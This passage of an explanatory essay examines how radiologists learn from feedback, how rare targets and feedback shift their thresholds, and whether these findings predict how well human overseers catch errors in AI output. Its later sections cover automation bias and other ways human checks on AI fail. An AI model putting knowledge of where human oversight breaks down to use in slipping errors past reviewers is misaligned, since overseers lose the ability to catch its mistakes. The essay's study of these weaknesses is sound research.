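1 / (0.004 × 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 1,667

Even if radiologists learned of every miss, they would hear of only one per 833 screens. A radiologist who read only the American minimum of 960 mammograms every two years would hear of one every three and a half years. European countries require at least 5,000 a year, according to *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*. At that volume, a radiologist would hear of a miss every four months.

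Radiologists learn about false alarms sooner and far more often than they learn about missed cancers. If the radiologist wrongly calls back 10% of healthy women, the same 1,667 screens produce about 166 false alarms, five correctly detected cancers and one missed cancer. Someone who learned only from these errors would have far more reason to call back fewer women than to call back more.

Danish figures show a smaller imbalance. *Screening mammography* reports on 54,808 screens in the Capital Region of Denmark in 2012–2013. First readers missed 199 cancers and raised 1,560 false alarms, about eight for every miss. After a second reading and a consensus decision, the number of missed cancers fell to 162, so the second reading revealed at least 37 of the first readers' misses almost immediately. Double reading therefore has the underrated advantage of giving first readers quick feedback, provided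 that someone tells them what they missed. Readers could learn nothing from the remaining 162 cancers until much later, and some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

### When does experience produce reliable intuition?

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist, distinguished between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in *Educating Intuition* (2001). In a kind environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, so his predictions came true and he grew more confident in them.

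In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. An expert's confidence is not enough, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals may have skill at some of their tasks and none at others.

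Radiology therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of finding. The entries in this table are rough judgments rather than measurements:

| Finding | Does its appearance reliably indicate disease? | How often does a reader see it? | When does a miss come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Usually | Often, in emergency work | Often within days, because the patient still can't walk |
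| Pneumonia | Less reliably | Often | Within days, or never if the patient recovers |
| Breast cancer at screening | Partly, since harmless tissue can look similar | About 4 in 1,000 screens | After months or years |
| Small cancerous lung nodule | Poorly on a single scan | Seldom, among many harmless nodules | After months or years |
| Tumour outside the area of interest | Depends on the tumour | Very rarely | After months or years, or never |
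| Guidewire left in a patient | Yes | Very rarely | When somebody happens to notice it |

Only hip fractures come close to meeting both conditions. A guidewire accidentally left in a patient looks much the same every time, but most radiologists will never get to practise finding one. For small lung nodules, more practice may not be enough, because a cancer and a harmless scar can look identical until one of them grows.

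Even in a kind environment, a radiologist could fail to look at part of a scan. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern judgments about something the expert has noticed, so they apply more directly to decision errors than to failures to look at a tumour.

### What practice improves

Some of the strongest evidence that practice helps comes from short courses with immediate feedback. Waite and colleagues describe an early experiment in which beginners looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in mammograms. They viewed 60 images three times a day for four days, and a computer beeped when they chose the wrong place. They became faster and better at finding the clusters. In a follow-up to the hip fracture experiment, people without medical training viewed 640 X-rays in under an hour, and the best of them reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for a neural network.

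These gains are impressive, but each course taught a single kind of finding, and the hip fracture results describe only the top performers. A skill learned in an hour may also fade. And because everyone improved while getting both practice and feedback, it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

Residents improve more slowly as residency goes on. A curve fitted to Dutch residents' scores on image questions levels off at 55.8% of the maximum. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a resident who answered every question would get about 78% right at that level. Waite and colleagues conclude that perceptual skill plateaus while readers still make many errors, and that the plateau probably continues after training. But the test may simply contain many hard questions, and it does not measure how often the same residents would miss a finding in ordinary work.

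For qualified radiologists, the usual measure of practice is how many scans they read. *A machine learning model* lists 14 studies that compared the number of mammograms radiologists read with their sensitivity. Eight found no association, five found that radiologists who read more had higher sensitivity, and one found a curved relationship. For specificity, five studies found no association, five found a positive one, one found a curved one and one found a negative one. Many of the studies had few readers, so those that found no association may have been too small to detect one. Still, if reading more mammograms greatly reduced misses, more of these studies should have detected the effect.

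One comparison suggests that routine practice may reduce false alarms more than misses. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms | 85% | 66% | 1.4 | −0.31 |
| 7 radiologists who did not | 84% | 56% | 1.2 | −0.42 |

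The routine readers had a slightly higher d′ and a stricter threshold. With the same false positive rate as the others, they would have found about 90% of the cancers. Instead, their extra skill showed up almost entirely as fewer false alarms. This may be because radiologists learn mainly from the errors they hear about, and they hear about false alarms soonest. This explanation is speculative, because the smaller group had only seven radiologists and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

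Years of experience are no better a guide to an individual's skill. In a test of 26 participants, some found lung nodules better than their rank would suggest. Robert Alexander afterward called experience "an uncertain predictor of expertise level" in AuntMinnie's *Image perception*.

### Why it is hard to test training in a clinic

To show that a course reduces missed cancers, researchers would have to follow real patients until the missed cancers were found. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 30% to 25%, they would need about 1,250 women with cancer in each group, which would take more than 300,000 screens per group. Differences between radiologists would increase these numbers further.

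A collection of cases with known answers is much easier to use. Radiologists can read the cases before and after a course and see at once what they missed. But most such collections have a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic does, so improvement on them may not carry over to work in which almost every scan is normal.

Waite and colleagues criticise the American board examinations because they consist largely of multiple-choice questions about selected images, most of them abnormal. Candidates know that one of the answers must be right and never have to search a whole scan. Without normal images, examiners also can't measure false positives. The University of Florida instead gives residents a simulated eight-hour shift with 65 complete cases, some of them normal. Residents write a report on each case, and senior radiologists score the reports against a key. This is closer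 to clinical work, but measuring residents' skill this way doesn't prove that the exercise improves it.

Another idea is to give each trainee more of the kinds of cases they tend to miss. One group built a program to predict which breast masses a trainee would miss, using the trainee's earlier results and features such as the mass's size and location. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.607, which means that, given one mass the trainee missed and one the trainee found, the program would pick out the missed one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Misses may be partly random, which would limit how well training could target them.

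### Does feedback improve skill or move the threshold?

Outcome feedback means telling people after a judgment whether it was right. Several experiments suggest that it changes how willing people are to report a target more than how well they can recognise one. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, about half of 518 adults received this feedback after every answer. It reduced their bias towards one answer but did not improve their ability to tell the images apart.

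The blood cell experiment gave a similar result. Untrained people were right on 68.6% of the images with feedback and 66.8% without it. Professionals were right on 80.1% with feedback and 79.3% without it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that feedback did not raise d′ in either group.

This differs from the rapid learning of hip fractures, possibly because feedback is most useful to people who don't yet know what the target looks like. The content of the feedback may also matter. When people in the hip experiment answered wrongly, arrows pointed to the relevant place on the X-ray. People who learn only that they misjudged a cell still have to work out which feature they should have noticed. Content can't be the whole explanation, though, because a simple beep was enough in the mammogram experiment.

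A radiologist may therefore learn little from being told only that a patient later turned out to have cancer. This could make the radiologist more cautious without making the next cancer easier to recognise. The radiologist might learn more from reviewing the old image with the tumour marked.

### Feedback can make people stricter or laxer about rare targets

Feedback also affects how people respond when targets become rare. In a 2018 experiment, David Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the purplish dots "blue", which is the opposite of the usual prevalence effect.

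In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback could explain the contradiction. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but only a tenth of the remaining 400 did. After this change, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their d′ stayed about the same, so the change was mainly in their threshold.

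Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of whatever information they have. Suppose someone misses 20% of targets and gives a false alarm on 20% of other images:

| In every 100 images | 50% targets | 10% targets |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 |
| "Yes" answers in total | 50 | 26 |

With feedback, this person learns that nine out of ten errors are now false alarms, and so says "yes" less often. Without feedback, they notice only that they are saying "yes" half as often as before. They may suspect that they are missing targets and start saying "yes" to more doubtful cases.

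A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, showed that the effect of feedback can last after the feedback stops. People who started without feedback became laxer when rounded shapes grew rare, but people who had just finished the version with feedback did not, apparently because they kept the strict threshold they had learned there.

The strict shift is the more dependable of the two. Caruso and colleagues found an extra shift of almost one standard deviation when feedback followed every answer. A summary of results after each block of images had no such effect, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the size of the prevalence effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce.

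Participants in these experiments had complete feedback or none, while the errors that radiologists hear about are mostly false alarms. Such one-sided feedback might make people even stricter than complete feedback does. But the radiologists in the study by Evans and her colleagues still called back a fifth of the healthy women, so fear of missing a cancer must make radiologists much more willing to call women back.

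### Do the effects last?

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) tested how long people keep a threshold they have learned. Over six days, 803 people used a phone app to judge whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 photographs, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanoma, and participants got complete feedback or none.

After a block with feedback, people were stricter on the next block if there had been few melanomas and laxer if there had been many. These shifts were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block, and d′ hardly changed in any condition.

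The shift was just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. It also did not appear to fade as the time between blocks increased, even when people waited a day or more. Only 16% of the pairs of blocks were that far apart, so the evidence about longer gaps is weaker than the size of the study suggests.

Wolfe proposes that the share of diseased cases in a training course might affect a reader's threshold long after the course ends, especially if the reader gets little feedback at work. If so, a course with many cancer cases would teach radiologists to report doubtful findings more often. He cautions that the blocks in his experiment were very similar. Someone who judges single photographs in training and then searches whole mammograms at work may not carry the threshold over.

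Doctors did no better at this task than people without medical training. Medical students did somewhat better than everyone else, perhaps because they had studied skin diseases recently. Only one of the 54 doctors was a dermatologist, so the result doesn't show how well specialists would do.

### Bursts of frequent targets

If a block full of targets makes people more willing to report one, it might counteract the effect of rarity. Peltier and Becker describe experiments in which Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, such as making them answer more slowly or having two people search together. The only method that raised the share of targets found was to interrupt the long stretches of rare targets from time to time with a short burst of frequent ones, and to give feedback only during the burst.

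The burst also raised the number of false alarms, which suggests a lower threshold for reporting targets rather than better discrimination. When another research group falsely told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty, the participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report cancer.

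At the d′ of the radiologists in the clinical half of Evans's study, a lower threshold that raised detection from 70% to 80% would also raise the false positive rate from 20% to about 30%. Among 10,000 women, 40 of them with cancer, radiologists would find four more cancers and call back about 1,000 more healthy women. A burst would be worth using only if a department found that trade-off acceptable, and such a department could also just ask its radiologists to call back more women.

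A burst may still work better than asking people to change their threshold, because they often can't do so at will. The feedback may not be essential. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers added extra trials that made targets seem more common. People found more of the rare targets even without feedback on the extra trials, though feedback improved accuracy further. The benefit seems to have come mainly from people expecting more targets.

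By 2016, Wolfe had some evidence that bursts helped airport screeners but had not yet been able to try them in radiology. For a radiologist, a burst could be 20 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, read at the start of the day with the answers given before any new patients. The laboratory results don't show whether the effect would last through the morning, or whether radiologists would respond at all if they knew the burst was artificial.

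### Planting known cases in ordinary work

Evans and colleagues suggest another use for the method they developed to study prevalence. A clinic could routinely slip cases with known answers into its radiologists' work to measure how many cancers they miss. Unlike an ordinary audit, this would not depend on a colleague's opinion or on waiting for patients to come back.

In the experiment, radiologists who called a planted cancer normal got no feedback, just as with a real patient. This made sense for the experiment, but a clinic that wanted its radiologists to learn would have to tell them about their misses too. They would then find out within minutes about mistakes that might otherwise take years to surface.

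Measuring each radiologist's miss rate would take many more planted cancers. The experiment divided 50 among 14 radiologists, so each saw only three or four, too few to judge anyone. Giving each radiologist 50 would take 700, and the margin of error for one who missed 30% of them would still be about 13 percentage points either way. The service read roughly 7,000 real mammograms in those nine months, judging by how much the 50 planted cancers raised prevalence. Adding 700 cancers would increase the workload by a tenth and raise prevalence from about 0.3% to about 9%.

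An audit large enough to grade individual radiologists would therefore also change the performance it was meant to measure. Radiologists would see cancer about 30 times as often as before, and that alone might lead them to find more of it in real patients and to call back more healthy women. A smaller audit could still estimate a whole department's miss rate or show radiologists a few of their own misses each year.

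### Does training help with abnormalities a reader has never seen?

All of the training described so far covers findings that people practised on. Radiologists also have to notice diseases that appeared in no course, and few researchers have directly tested whether practice on known findings helps with unknown ones. The hip fracture results do not settle the question, and Waite and colleagues report that radiologists' skill at searching images does not carry over to tasks outside radiology.

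The blood cell experiment included a modest form of transfer. Untrained people first practised on cells that experts had found fairly easy to classify, until they got 80% right. The main test added the most ambiguous cells, which they had never seen. Over the whole test, they distinguished cancerous cells from healthy ones with about 68% accuracy, which was still better than chance, but the new cells were harder examples of a category they had already learned.

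Practice at finding one target can also focus people's attention on that target. In the experiment with extra trials, people improved mostly at finding the target that appeared often in those trials, and they seemed to search for its features. A training course on nodules might likewise make radiologists quicker to notice round white spots without helping them notice a broken rib.

There is still reasonable cause for optimism, because radiologists get a great deal of practice with normal anatomy, even though they get very little with any one rare disease. At 4 cancers per 1,000 screens, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 4,980 women without breast cancer. According to the global-focal model, experts recognise disease as a departure from a mental pattern of what is normal. If so, they would not need to have seen a particular abnormality before to recognise it.

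Experts can detect some abnormalities very quickly. According to AuntMinnie's article, eye-tracking studies found that radiologists could tell normal from abnormal stacks of 26 prostate MRI images when each image appeared for as little as 48 milliseconds, or about a second and a quarter for the whole stack. This suggests that radiologists can form a quick overall impression even when no single image shows everything. But prostate disease is familiar to them, and if they know they are looking for it, they may recognise its usual signs rather than notice that something is abnormal.

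Noticing a departure from normal also isn't enough, because healthy people vary. An extra rib, for example, is unusual but harmless. A radiologist who didn't know which oddities were harmless and reported them all would raise many false alarms. Lack of knowledge can also lead to missed findings. The radiologists who missed the dent in the thigh bone on the knee X-ray had seen plenty of normal knees, but probably did not know the sign.

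Most radiologists overlooked the missing collarbone, which is stronger evidence against relying on knowledge of normal anatomy because noticing an absent bone requires no special knowledge of disease. Experience also did not clearly protect radiologists from missing a large breast tumour while marking lung nodules. Knowing what is normal may help only in the parts of an image that a reader is checking for anything unusual.

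Researchers could directly test whether knowledge of normal anatomy helps people find unfamiliar abnormalities by training two groups to find lung nodules, one with many varied normal scans and one with few. Both groups would then read scans in which some patients had an abnormality that neither group had seen, with instructions to report anything that looked wrong. If the knowledge transfers, the first group should find more of the new abnormalities without raising more false alarms. To test whether it also helps people notice such abnormalities when they are not looking for anything unusual, the researchers would have to leave out the instruction, and could then use each participant only once.

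## Does this evidence apply to people who check the work of AI systems?

Organisations that use AI systems often rely on people to check the output and catch its mistakes. Like radiologists, these overseers go through large amounts of material that is mostly sound, looking for occasional errors, some of them of a kind nobody has ever shown them. The research on radiologists suggests an argument about how well they will do:

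1. Practice with feedback trains people's judgment on the kinds of error that the feedback covers.
2. The feedback does not cover errors that are rare and unfamiliar.
3. An overseer who relies on this kind of judgment will therefore miss many of those errors.

Short courses with immediate feedback support the first premise, although in the blood cell experiment feedback changed people's thresholds without improving their skill. The second premise is nearly true by definition for errors nobody has seen before, but it is weaker for known but rare errors, because a trainer can plant copies of them.

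Even if both premises are true, the conclusion requires assuming that skill at spotting familiar errors doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Someone who knows what correct output looks like might notice a strange mistake immediately. The conclusion also applies only to overseers who rely on trained judgment, since someone who tests a program by running it doesn't need to recognize faulty code by reading it.

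### X-rays of patients who never existed

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing that assumption. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists from six countries a mix of real and AI-generated X-rays. One set contained ChatGPT images of various body parts, and the other contained chest X-rays from a specialised image generator.

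The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 had realised that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). After being told about the fakes, the radiologists correctly classified an average of 75% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the chest set, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

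The ten radiologists who noticed nothing had seen many fake X-rays, so a single one in an ordinary day's work would probably be even easier to miss. But they had been asked to judge image quality and had no reason to question whether the patients existed. Once they did question it, they could tell many of the fakes from real images, so their knowledge of real X-rays evidently gave them some ability to detect a kind of error that most had probably never practised on.

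The radiologists' years of experience did not predict how well they did, although 17 people are too few to rule out a modest link. Specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. Many of the signs Tordjman lists are in the bones, such as surfaces that are too smooth and fractures that are too clean, so detailed knowledge of normal bones may have helped.

An accuracy of 75% would still be of little use for finding rare fakes. With a neutral threshold, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, a radiologist at this level would have a 75% chance of catching it and would wrongly suspect about 250 real ones.

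### When the AI suggests the wrong answer

Most people who check an AI system's work see its answer before they decide whether it is right. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, including its errors and omissions. Automation bias can make people miss errors they know how to recognise.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

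| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who read mammograms use these categories routinely, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the drop. The argument from feedback therefore omits an important reason why overseers miss errors.

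However, the table probably exaggerates the harm of a wrong suggestion. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above its usual level, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the results cannot be applied directly to practice. A real system would also make fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, which might lead people to trust it more and check it less. The effect of each wrong suggestion could therefore be larger or smaller in practice.

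Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong.

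The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, or from ten cancers found to between five and six. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, which means they called back fewer of these women. They would have called back more if they had simply followed the marks.

One possible reason is that a low-scoring mark can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three AI marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it. Another possibility is that the readers were stricter about calling women back in the second session for reasons unrelated to the AI, since they called back fewer women in both groups. The session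 with AI always came second, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. But a stricter threshold alone should also have lowered sensitivity for the cancers that the AI marked correctly.

The unaided readers called back 79% of the healthy women the AI had wrongly marked. People and AI apparently find many of the same healthy breasts suspicious, which limits how well either can correct the other. Overlapping errors limit a second human reader in the same way.

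In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to a narrower visual search. Readers did fixate on these cancers less often with AI, but the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second. A 6% drop can hardly explain why they missed so many more cancers, unless they stopped looking at exactly the places that mattered. They may have looked at the tumours but decided they were probably harmless because the AI hadn't marked them.

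People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had, so removing the AI's name from its suggestions would probably not solve the problem.

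A person checking an AI system's work may know the right answer and still act on the system's wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents saw estimates of cancer risk from a language model, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents gave the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to match the estimate. A test of classification alone would have missed these errors.

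### Reading first and seeing explanations

Pesapane's experiment gives little support to the remedy of having people form their own opinion before they see the AI's, although he recommends this to residents. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions, 30% of which the researchers had moved one category away from the AI's real output. When the suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading to match the wrong suggestion in 33.9%.

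These figures fell to 17.8% and 17.2% when the radiologists also saw heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. But the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice by then, so practice may explain some of the improvement. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, were right 61.7% of the time with predictions from a biased AI and 63.9% when it also gave explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

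Kunar tested the order of reading with rarer cancers. She gave groups of 20 students without medical training 1,000 mammograms at a time, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box sometimes marked a suspicious area, as in computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that flags possible cancers for radiologists:

| | Box on the cancer | Box in the wrong place | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mammograms with cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
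| 900 mammograms without cancer | – | 225 | 675 |

Participants missed many more cancers when the box was missing or in the wrong place. Their reliance on the boxes was partly reasonable, because only 20 of the 695 mammograms without a box (about one in 35) contained a cancer, compared with one in ten overall. Any AI that catches most errors makes the remaining ones rarer, so people are likely to miss a larger share of them.

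In the first experiment, people could choose whether to see the boxes after giving their own answer. They asked for the boxes on only 34% of the mammograms, and missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). In the second experiment, everyone had to search first and was then shown the boxes. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes and raised no more false alarms.

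Kunar's result is more encouraging than Pesapane's, but it comes from students judging artificially inserted tumours. Reading an image before seeing the computer's prompts may also lose its value if people don't take the first reading seriously. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image on the first pass when they knew that prompts would follow, perhaps because they relied on the prompts to catch what they missed.

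Earlier experience with CAD is a reason for caution about these remedies. American spending on the technology exceeded $400 million a year, but Kunar reports that studies in clinics found little benefit in cancer detection. She notes that developers usually test such systems on sets of images in which cancer is far more common than in screening clinics.

### Reports drafted by AI

Some AI systems draft a report, which a radiologist corrects and signs. This is closer to how many people oversee AI outside medicine, because the AI produces a complete piece of work and the person has to find the errors in it.

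In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CTs, sometimes starting from a draft and sometimes from a standard template that described a normal chest. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports, with one to three errors planted in half of them. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with the drafts and 573 seconds with the templates. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors when they began as drafts and 0.38 when they began as templates.

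This is a good result for the drafts, but the experiment is too small to show that they are safe. The averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports with the drafts and 11 in 29 without them. If errors occur independently, the drafts could do anything from reducing the error rate by about 70% to increasing it by about 75%. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

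The program highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, real or invented, so a reader could go straight to an invented nodule and check it against the scan. If the draft left out a real nodule, the program had nothing to highlight, and the reader had to find the nodule as if there were no draft. Combining the two kinds of error in one average could hide a problem with omissions.

*RadMatch*, a system for evaluating radiology reports, provides a larger test of error-finding. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged the errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted:

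| Errors planted in a report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists rarely saw errors in correct reports and logged most of the planted ones, but the gap between the number planted and the number logged grew with the number of errors. Disagreement about what counts as an error may explain part of this gap. The researchers intended every planted error to matter clinically, but the radiologists considered 71% of the invented findings insignificant. The radiologists also knew that their only task was to find errors, which a busy radiologist signing drafts might easily forget.

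Corrections can make an AI's work worse, too. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight residents and medical students write reports on 35 chest X-rays. In one session, an AI had already filled in the report form. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 for free-text reports and 0.71 when the readers started from the AI's entries. The AI alone scored 0.81, so on average the readers' changes moved its answers away from the experts' view.

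That comparison somewhat favours the AI, since the researchers trained it on X-rays from the same hospital and the readers were junior. It still shows that adding a human check doesn't always improve the result, because the errors an overseer introduces can outweigh the ones they correct.

Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that AI drafts of X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient in live practice at an American health system, with no loss of clinical accuracy. The AI also flagged unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Reviewing drafts can evidently work in a hospital, but average accuracy is a poor measure of a rare kind of mistake, because a few bad reports among thousands would barely change it.

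### AI that finds cancers

The best evidence in favour of AI comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The first row of the table follows from the other two:

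| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening with AI support found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms, since specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

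The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline slightly overstates the evidence. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), though the trial did show that AI was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Sensitivity counts all the additional cancers as successes, although some might have surfaced later and some might never have caused trouble.

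In the German study PRAIM, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in ordinary breast screening (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). They estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and that radiologists called back slightly fewer women when they used AI. The radiologists chose when to use it, so this was not a randomised trial, but the estimate remained similar when the researchers adjusted for these choices in different ways. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and does not always become dangerous. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI system.

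PRAIM also shows how people respond to different kinds of AI output. The system labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal". If it rated a mammogram highly suspicious but the radiologist had already called it normal, it displayed a warning that pointed to a specific place and prompted a second look. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The label "normal" gave radiologists the opposite task of finding cancers that the AI had overlooked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms and 30 seconds on those without a label. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the system classified as normal, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, where nobody saw the label, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

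The gap of 16 cancers could be a sign of automation bias. But radiologists in the AI group sent about the same share of these mammograms to a consensus discussion as those in the control group (5.2% compared with 5.1%) and called back slightly more of the women, so they were not simply accepting the label. The numbers are small, and radiologists' choices about when to use the AI may have made the groups different. Even if the label caused all 16 misses, the warnings helped find far more cancers than that.

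These studies weaken the general claim that people work badly with AI, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can catch an AI's unknown faults. In both studies, researchers and radiologists knew what the AI was looking for, and later diagnoses could show whether the AI had found it. Someone checking an AI for new kinds of mistakes has no defined target and no reliable way to learn what they missed.

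### Which readers gain from AI?

The people who benefit most from correct AI output may also be misled most when it is wrong. In the experiment by Khoobi and colleagues, novices' accuracy improved more than the experienced residents' did. Pesapane mentions a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

But in Dratsch and colleagues' study, less experienced radiologists were also more likely to follow wrong suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. In Pesapane's experiment, which had two readers at each of three experience levels, the least experienced followed 41.7% of the altered suggestions that came first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. A hospital that gives AI to junior staff because it lacks specialists could therefore have better results on most days but worse ones when the AI is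 wrong.

Eye tracking suggests how the same habit could produce both effects. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They looked longer at suspicious areas and spent less time on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked the tumour, but it leaves less time to find one elsewhere.

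### Text, code and automatic checks

Checking an AI's written work differs from reading a scan in ways that may help the overseer. The overseer can reread a paragraph, look up a quotation or redo a calculation. A programmer can run AI-written code on examples with known answers. The overseer can use these methods without having seen a similar error before, so the argument from feedback doesn't apply to them.

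Still, people also overlook errors in text. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers planted 150 errors, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, in 100 of 200 ordinary reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, other fully trained radiologists found 80.0%, and GPT-4 found 82.7%. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and half of the reports contained at least one. They might miss a larger share if almost all the reports were correct. It is uncertain how far this applies to code, since running a program may make a fault obvious even if it is invisible on the page.

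Automatic checks and checklists can do much of the checking that would otherwise depend on human attention, but somebody first has to think of the errors they should catch. The checklist that helped radiologists find the breast tumour on the lung scan would not have drawn their attention to a guidewire.

Monitoring many outputs together can reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's breast screening AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients. They found that the data differed enough from earlier data that the system's threshold needed resetting. A radiologist looking at one mammogram at a time would have had little chance of seeing this. But this kind of monitoring works best for faults that affect many cases, and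 it would probably miss a single dangerous error.

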